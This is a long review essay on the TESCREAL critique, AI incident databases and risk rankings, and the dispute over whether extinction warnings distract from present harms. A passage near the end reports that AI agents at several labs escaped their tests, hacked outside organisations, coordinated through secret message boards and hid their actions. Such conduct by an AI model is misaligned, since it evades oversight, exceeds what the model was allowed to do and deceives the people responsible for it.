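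The argument relies on published writings and known grants, not a secret plan, so "conspiracy" is an unfair word for it. But the progressive wings do make it harder to speak of a single ideology, since a socialist who wants the state to pay for everyone's longer life may agree on very little else with an Extropian who wants free markets to provide it.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, defends a position between the two. The article compares the loudest voices in AI to Republicans and Democrats, who fight constantly but would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will transform the world soon, and that intelligent beings descended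 from humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI but do not accept transhumanism.

Torres replied in an online FAQ that they never classed everyone in the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", and that an effective altruist who works only on poverty or animal welfare would not count. The paper also says that many people building AGI do not hold these views. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the bundle's influence harder to measure, because it is unclear how much of the bundle a person must believe to count as a TESCREAList. Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his online profile, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, but he may have been joking.

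Torres says that people like Yudkowsky and people like Andreessen disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper, as saying that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

Even if the visions match, people's views on risk determine whether they try to build AGI or stop it. Yudkowsky wants AI research to pause indefinitely. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is. Yet Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about safety. If the same ideology can lead some people to build AGI and others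 to campaign against it, we can't predict much about what someone will do from knowing that they hold it.

### Intelligence and utopia

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. In messages from 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and some members worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that would have deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120.

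The hope of utopia has a long history too. Galton wrote a novel about a society where people had to pass tests before having children. More recently, the transhumanist David Pearce has called for "paradise engineering" throughout the universe, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted "unlimited intelligence and energy" before the end of the decade.

Some of these examples are ugly, and effective altruists should not dismiss them. But Torres told the Truthdig audience that their first article on the subject catalogued "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", and a catalogue of the worst examples cannot show how common such views are. DAIR's page says that discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. To support that claim, researchers would have to survey people who work on AGI and compare them with, say, other software engineers.

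Torres also fears that people could use utopian hopes to justify violence. They gave up longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent, and they ask what anyone would refuse to do if the reward were paradise. Brennan answers that Torres has found little evidence of people acting on the grim thought experiments of the movements Torres criticizes, and that effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. Much of what alarms Torres, such as raising money and advising governments, is what every social movement does.

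### Fear of extinction without longtermism

Of the ideologies in the bundle, longtermism most directly calls for work on AGI. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, living as digital minds. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, more than 100 million times the present population. In a 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when judging actions, we may "simply ignore" their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

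Torres objects that the 1.3 billion people in poverty today hardly matter on such a scale. They also distinguish longtermism from ordinary concern for future generations. Someone can care about climate change and nuclear waste without believing humanity has a duty to fill the universe with as many people as possible.

But people can fear extinction without this arithmetic. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger within decades, and that philosophers treat cases with huge stakes and tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve rather than advice to follow. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is over the facts, because anyone who thought AI might kill everyone in 30 years would worry about it, whatever they thought about trillions of future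 people.

Gebru's account supports this. She told the Truthdig audience that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, had not belonged to the bundle. She said Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and wondered whether some scientists want to feel important. That might explain Bengio's worry, but it doesn't show whether the worry is justified.

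People can also criticise longtermism without an argument about its ancestry. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to what their subtitle calls "longtermist abstractions". They examine funders' spending, including the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research on alignment. Readers can check that figure and debate whether the money was well spent.

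### Belief and profit in the AI companies

The ties between these movements and the AI companies are well documented. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, approached Thiel for money after the Singularity Summit. Thiel invested, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an early developer of Skype. Legg had earlier suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the title of Goertzel's book.

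Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* influenced Musk and Thiel. The next year they joined Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to start OpenAI, which later received $30 million from Open Philanthropy. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies.

Longtermism's part in this is less clear than effective altruism's. Of the five people Globaia names as leading longtermists, four are philosophers and only Musk has founded an AI company. The $500 million was also an investment, so Bankman-Fried stood to make money from it whatever he believed.

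Lists of ties can also exaggerate them. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but according to its own note, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Gebru said that Musk announced xAI the day after he signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but Globaia gives the gap as three months.

The profit motive explains much of the later spending without any appeal to ideology. Microsoft reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, over 300 times as much as Open Philanthropy had given. Microsoft sells office software, so it has an obvious reason to want a machine that can do office work. Alibaba, which built many of the notable models of 2025, does not appear in the history of donors and mailing lists. Armed forces have their own reasons to want capable machines, and they funded AI research decades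 before LessWrong existed.

Gebru herself calls the bundle a "secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations", because billionaires who follow it are meant to save humanity, not to give up their wealth. This could help explain why rich people like the ideas, but it also means that much of the spending might have happened without the ideas.

The two motives probably mattered at different times. Goertzel's 2007 book described general intelligence as an unpopular subject, and Gebru remembers AI researchers laughing at Musk's early warnings. An investor who cared only about returns had little reason to back a company with DeepMind's goal in 2010, so belief in AGI probably helped it get started. By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million users, and investors could see a market without believing in AGI. On this evidence, the movements helped create some of the leading companies, but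 there is much less reason to think they drive the whole industry now.

Torres's more recent articles focus on what technology leaders want for the future. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, argues that many of them, including Musk and Thiel, would see the replacement of humans by digital successors as progress. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, opens with an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. His hesitation is weak evidence about why he invested in DeepMind some 15 years earlier.

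### Systems with a defined job

Gebru and Torres base their practical advice on the argument that engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and that a system meant for any task has no specific job to test it against. In 2022 Meta advertised a model called Galactica as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

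General systems also need more data than their builders can check. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after an investigation found child sexual abuse material in it. OpenAI's filters depended on Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. An executive at Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, said investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although large models performed poorly in those languages.

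The harms are real, but their connection to eugenics is the weakest part of the argument. Social media companies with no plan to build AGI have also paid contractors badly to look at disturbing material. Narrow systems can discriminate too, as Buolamwini and Gebru showed when they tested commercial face recognition. They could measure that bias because the software had a defined job, which let them count its mistakes for each group of people. This is good support for the paper's advice and does not depend on the history of transhumanism. Raji, Bender and their colleagues reached a similar conclusion about testing general abilities by asking what benchmarks measure.

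The advice has drawbacks, because people use one general model for many jobs that nobody would build a separate system to do. A hospital could instead choose one use for a general model, such as summarising patients' notes, and test the model for that use. But its patients can ask the same model for medical advice at home, and the hospital's test would not show whether its answers are safe.

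## How harms are defined, recorded and ranked

If a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice at home, the harm is counted only if someone notices it, traces it to the advice and reports it. Journalists, legislators and researchers work from reported cases, and this affects which harms they think are common.

### How a harm reaches a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system failed, make a record that survives, and pass it to somebody who reports it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition.

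A harm caused by software can go unrecorded for several reasons before it reaches an incident database. A welfare claimant whose payments stop because software marked her as a probable fraud notices at once, but a job applicant whom software ranked too low for an interview may never learn that anything happened. The claimant may blame a clerk, because the agency accuses her of fraud in a letter that doesn't mention software. If she complains, the agency keeps the record and has little reason to publish it. A reporter is more likely to take up the story if hundreds of people have the same complaint. A database contributor then has to come across the article, and an editor has to decide whether a formula that adds up points for missed appointments is an AI system.

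If half of all cases survived each of the six filters, one in 64 would reach the database. Nobody knows the real rates, and they must differ greatly between harms. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user has a good chance of getting through, as does a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, a harm that probably won't get through. No applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

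Slow harms are also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone can report. Every account in the study came from a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, not from a child.

AI safety researchers have a similar complaint. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that news outlets prefer stories that are novel, emotional or fatal, so databases built from news are likely to miss non-fatal, technical cases in which a model schemed against its user. The filters favour sudden harms to people a reporter can name more than they favour either field.

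Developers keep incident records too, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse them. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who do not have to publish the reports.

### Two counts of incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 with support from the Partnership on AI. The database covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to accept. By spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit an article when they happen to read one, so what a small group reads strongly influences what the database includes.

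Stanford HAI reports that the database gained 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The editors' checks make the records more reliable but slow the work down. Coverage leans towards English-language media and well-publicised cases.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to collect many more cases. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The OECD does not verify the articles.

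By spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It added 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database added in all of 2025. It draws on news in several languages, but it cannot include a harm that no established outlet covers.

Many of the OECD monitor's entries are repeats. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death is likely to be recorded as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor and the smaller AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The monitor returned 77 American matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, six of which were individual cases.

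### Why a count can rise

Policy reports include these counts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, charts the OECD's records through August 2026 alongside its own assessment of the main risks. But a count combines three things that Mengesha and colleagues want to separate: how readily people report harms, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm.

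Changes in reporting alone can raise or lower a count of AI harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while harms that have become routine get less coverage. It suggests that the second effect is much larger, in which case the true number of harms could be growing faster than the count. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events since, so a jump in its count around that date may be due to the software.

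Self-driving cars show most clearly how the amount of use affects the number of recorded harms, because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Reports of crashes that caused injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance these cars drove rose from 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 reported crashes per million miles to 5.4, although the 2025 mileage is extrapolated from company announcements.

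Their estimate for chatbots is much rougher. They calculate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of such conversations rose by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

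Both totals are probably too high. The team applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot, and OpenAI had measured bad responses in what it called challenging conversations, which are presumably harder to handle than most. If the direction of change is right, a campaigner could truthfully say that harm had grown while a company said, also truthfully, that its product had become safer. Planning crisis services requires the total, while judging a chatbot's design requires the rate.

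Shares of news coverage are even harder to interpret. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some now receive a smaller share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while the harm grows, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

### Lists of kinds of harm

Other projects list types of harm, including some that have never happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the largest of these, the AI Risk Repository. Its team has collected more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the latest version added nine frameworks from governments, companies and academics.

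In an early version, 76% of the documents covered failures and limitations of AI systems, and about 40% mentioned misinformation, according to an article by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. The welfare of AI systems made up less than 1% of the risks. These percentages measure what gets written about, not how often people are harmed. More papers on an imagined disaster would raise its share even if it never happened, and unreported evictions would not affect the figures, however many there were.

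The repository works better as a checklist. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) used the repository's 24 subdomains to identify which risks OpenAI's safety policy prioritized and which it left out.

For *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Renee Shelby, a sociologist at Google, and her colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mainly from computing research, and sorted the harms into five types from the standpoint of the people affected. Representational harms demean a social group, allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities, and quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups. The other two types are interpersonal harms, such as stalking, and harms to society as a whole, such as damage to elections. The taxonomy doesn't include how often each type of harm occurs or how likely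 it is, so readers can use it to find types missing from a list but not to judge how much those types matter.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to a scientific review. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote it with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. It assesses research on general-purpose AI, so a simple program for scoring welfare claims falls outside its scope. The first edition, in 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy and the environment. The 2026 edition omits these sections and concentrates on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and lost jobs.

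According to the report, most of the safety frameworks that leading developers have voluntarily published cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous AI behaviour. Only a minority cover large-scale unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

| Instrument | Who compiles it | What enters | What is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteer contributors and human editors | Alleged harms and near misses | Non-English sources, slow harms |
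| OECD monitor | The OECD, using language models | Events in the news | Harms without news coverage |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Researchers at MIT | Risks named in earlier frameworks | Risks that few authors write about |
| Shelby's taxonomy | Researchers, several at Google | Harms described mainly in computing research | Frequency and size |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Research on general-purpose AI | Narrow systems, bias, the environment |

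### Harms that investors hear about

Shelby's categories help show which harms companies treat as risks. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to the filings of the companies involved. They used two Claude models for most of the sorting and checked samples by hand.

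The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and for 2% of harms to society. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company had warned investors about the first type of risk, but it did not warn them about the second before or after the event.

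The test was generous because a general sentence about a type of risk was enough for a match. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. But disclosure is improving, as filings did not mention the type of risk in 68% of incidents in 2022 and in 26% in the first half of 2026.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings once someone can sue or fine them over it. This fits the pattern, but the study had data only on what companies disclosed, not on what the incidents cost. Companies can also legally omit a harm that costs investors nothing, because the filings exist to protect investors. The study excluded private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brings it under the same rules.

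### Data workers

The people who label and filter training data are easy to miss. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found no way to filter the AI Incident Database for cases involving workers. A search by keyword and by hand found 57 among the 721 incidents then on file. The database's classification had a field for the data that went into a system but did not cover the people who produced it.

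The OECD monitor's label for workers covered both people whose jobs AI changed and people who build AI. Many of the cases came from arts and entertainment, probably because Hollywood's strikes got so much press. The label could also include a case about a data labeller in Nairobi, but a legislator would have trouble finding it.

The best-known figures on pay come from journalists. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that the Kenyans who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI's filters took home at most $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also had to cover costs such as buildings and managers. These figures describe one employer several years ago, and pay elsewhere may be higher or lower.

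Evidence on the effects of disturbing material comes largely from lawsuits. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, and judged most of the cases severe. Moderators do a different job from data labellers, but they look at similar material. The people he examined were involved in a case against Facebook's owner, so they are not a random sample, and the rate among all moderators could be much lower.

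The Data Workers' Inquiry started in 2024 with 15 data workers, in countries including Kenya and Venezuela, studying their own workplaces. They interviewed colleagues and published the results as essays, films and podcasts, with support from Gebru's institute, DAIR, and two research institutions in Berlin. Like the refinery neighbours who took their own air samples, they did research that nobody with more resources had done. Workers know what to ask, and their colleagues may be more open with them than with a professor. But many data workers have signed confidentiality agreements. Because the inquiry depends on people willing to talk, it can document some workers' experiences but cannot measure how common they are.

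Better reporting would not fully solve the problem, because incident databases list events, and some harms, such as a year of low pay, don't happen on a particular date.

### Communities near data centres

Figures on AI's environmental burden are mostly totals. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand. Training xAI's Grok 4 model released an estimated 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, as much as 17,000 cars emit in a year.

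Lynch also writes that a year's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o may take more water than 1.2 million people need for drinking. People drink only two or three litres a day, but an American uses about 300 litres a day at home, so the same water would meet the household needs of roughly 10,000 Americans.

Such totals give little information about harm to people who live nearby. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released, but exhaust from a gas turbine does the most harm to people who live downwind, and water taken from a dry valley matters more than water taken from a large river.

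South Memphis is the best-known American example. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center reported that xAI had 35 gas turbines without air permits at its data centre there. The nearby neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had a lot of industrial pollution. The company and local officials maintained that temporary turbines did not need permits in their first year. In July the county issued permits for 15 of the turbines. City leaders also pointed to the tax revenue the site would bring, which is a real benefit but may not reach the residents who breathe the exhaust.

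In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues estimated that air pollution linked to American data centres could cause more than $20 billion in health damage a year by 2030, and that the burden per household could be 200 times greater in the worst-affected communities than in the least affected. This is a model projection at the high end of the team's scenarios, and the pollution comes partly from the power stations that supply the data centres.

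Residents' cases usually fail the second of Mengesha's filters. If a child near the turbines has an asthma attack, no doctor can say that a chatbot's power supply caused it. To establish a link, researchers would have to compare illness rates over several years, with air monitors in the right places. The case would meet the OECD's definition, which includes harm to communities and the environment from the development of AI. An editor elsewhere might reject it because no AI system malfunctioned.

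### A worked ranking

Suppose that a funder has perfect records and still has to choose between harms. One simple method multiplies four numbers:

score = probability × people × severity × weight

Severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. The weight is 1 unless the funder thinks harm to some people should count more.

In the first of two invented cases, a faulty benefits system has taken money from 30,000 families. Each family's loss is certain and has a severity of 0.02, so fifty such losses count as much as one death. In the second, an AI system has a 0.1% chance of helping to cause a million deaths.

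| Assumptions | Families | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 × 30,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 600 | 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 1 × 1 = 1,000 |
| Families' weight doubled | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Families' weight doubled, catastrophe ten times likelier | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Starting weight, catastrophe ten times less likely | 600 | 100 |

With the starting values, the catastrophe ranks first. If the funder doubles the families' weight because they are poor, they rank first instead. Raising the chance of catastrophe to 1% then puts the catastrophe first again. The unit of counting also matters. If each family has three members and the funder counts people, the families score 1,800 without any extra weight.

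#### Evidence for the probability

An auditor can use bank records to establish how much the families lost. Safety researchers have no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they often ask experts to estimate how likely it is.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the MIT repository's 24 types of risk. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably severe damage to something like democracy.

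AI with dangerous capabilities ranked first, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe if organisations took no new precautions. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. Critics often accuse AI safety of neglecting two of the five, environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

These numbers are shaky. An expert who had no idea and spread her answer evenly over the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the figure for the top risk. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would make at least one catastrophe within five years about 71% likely. The risks overlap, so the implied probability is lower, but most of the panel may not have believed anything close to it. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs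 and are not calibrated frequencies.

The probability estimates could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Many AI ethics researchers conclude that these guesses should not be weighed against documented injuries. Safety researchers can answer that a funder who refuses to write down a probability still acts on one, and that nobody can correct an estimate she does not disclose.

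#### Who bears the harm

A harm scale takes a position even without weights, especially if it measures harm in money, though a weight of 2 for poor families may look more like bias. If 30,000 families lost $3,000 each, the total would be $90 million. Saeri and colleagues' scale would rate this as "substantial" harm, the third of its five levels, and would give the same rating to a single bank's loss of $90 million. The families might lose their homes, while the bank might not change its dividend.

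The scale also treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match across kinds of harm. They asked separately who was most vulnerable, and the experts named AI users and the general public.

AI ethics researchers also tend to care that the same people often bear one harm after another. A family that loses its benefits through an error may also live near the turbines that pollute the air. Separate rankings of benefits errors and air pollution would each count part of the damage, but neither would show that both harms fell on the same household.

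#### People who do not exist yet

A catastrophe that kills a million people leaves billions alive, so counting future generations hardly changes the example. Counting them matters more if the catastrophe is extinction.

Extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive. Even without counting their descendants, it scores higher than the families' 600 if its probability is above about one in 13 million. If a funder puts the probability at one in 100 million, extinction scores 80 and the families rank first. If she also counts 100 future people for every person alive, extinction scores about 8,000 and ranks first. Longtermism changes the ranking only when the probability of extinction is very small, which is also when the evidence for that probability is likely to be weakest.

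#### What the score leaves out

The score measures the size of a problem, but a funder also needs to know how much her money would reduce it. In the first line of the table, a grant that won back nine-tenths of the families' money would remove 540 of their 600 points. The same grant spent on safety research would remove 10 of 1,000 points if it cut the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%, and 500 if it halved the chance. Safety researchers seldom know which effect is more likely, while a lawyer can often estimate the odds of winning a benefits case.

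The formula also leaves out the families' claim to repayment. The agency wrongly took their money and owes it back, even if another problem scores higher.

Some events belong under both present harms and future risks. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), an opinion piece that puts present harms first, retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to describe a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly stated that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off to help intercept the ship when officials found the mistake.

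An ordinary chatbot error that could have started a war between nuclear powers, but hurt nobody, scores close to zero for harm done. It might score very highly for the risk of war, even though no machine escaped human control. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn enough from. A similar record for AI would give safety researchers better evidence for their probability estimates and ethics researchers more cases of people trusting unreliable systems too much.

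## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) quotes the letter's question about whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

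Many critics responded that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. This distraction claim came up again in the autumn of 2026, after another round of warnings. People on both sides often assert or deny it without data.

### What the critics claim

The pause letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper to support its warnings. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a fourth author replied within days that regulators should look at what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power, rather than at imaginary digital minds.

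In June an editorial in Nature gave two reasons to stop talking about doomsday. The first was that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of AI Now told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert", which is what Gieryn called boundary work.

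In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how warnings of extinction would draw attention from present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to. If extinction becomes a global priority, other problems will get less attention. Richards and colleagues add that a rule written for one danger can make another harder to address. Restricting the release of open models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

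Gebru's recent version of the argument puts more weight on what companies gain. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty products. She said they were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

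Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, objects that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to low-wage workers and marginalised people don't matter until then (quoted on the web page *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*). This is a moral objection, so data on budgets cannot settle it. But it applies only to people who want to wait, and someone can work on preventing extinction without asking anyone else to stop helping low-wage workers and marginalised people.

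Some people in the industry, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Nick Clegg made a similar argument while he was Meta's president of global affairs, and so did Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Meta was giving away the weights of its models at the time, so it had a commercial reason to play down dangers that might have led to limits on releasing them. If a company's interest discredits warnings of extinction, it should also discredit Clegg's dismissal of them.

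The claim is partly factual, that attention or money moved away from present harms, and partly a judgement that it should not have. The judgement depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues think it extremely unlikely and compare it to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would think the money should have moved sooner.

### The dispute of September 2026

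In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had escaped from their tests and hacked other organisations. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Altman, Amodei and Musk then called for AI development to slow down.

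Gebru told WIRED that the talk of doom was "meant to distract us". Dave Moskovitz (2026) posted a passage on Mastodon in which she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She argued that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly and whether the builder had the right permits, and nobody discusses whether the bridge was ethical or sentient.

Her comparison is a good reminder of who is responsible. OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and saying that they "went rogue" makes this easier to forget. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do next. Engineers study in detail how a bridge failed so that they can build the next one better. In this failure, some 1,200 agents coordinated through secret message boards and tried to hide what they had done. Someone has to work out why, which is ordinary AI safety research, and a court could hold OpenAI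 liable in the meantime.

Writers on the American left disagreed about the warnings. Lennard (2026) argued in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient way" for executives to avoid the harms their products already cause, whatever the executives really believe. On the same day, Futrelle concluded in The Nation that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

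Two days later, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, called extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage. The next day the magazine published a reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), which points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf. False alarms about overpopulation or the Large Hadron Collider are a reason to demand evidence, but they do not show that the alarm about AI is false.

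All four writers distrust the companies, and they disagree mainly about whether the warnings help or hinder people who want to restrain the industry. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why anyone lets private firms build something that their own staff call deadly. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) likewise argues that managing existential risks means challenging the industry's concentrated power. Both articles use talk of extinction to argue for more regulation, which counts against the claim that such talk weakens the case for it.

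### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments held in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts, all about catastrophic risks, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

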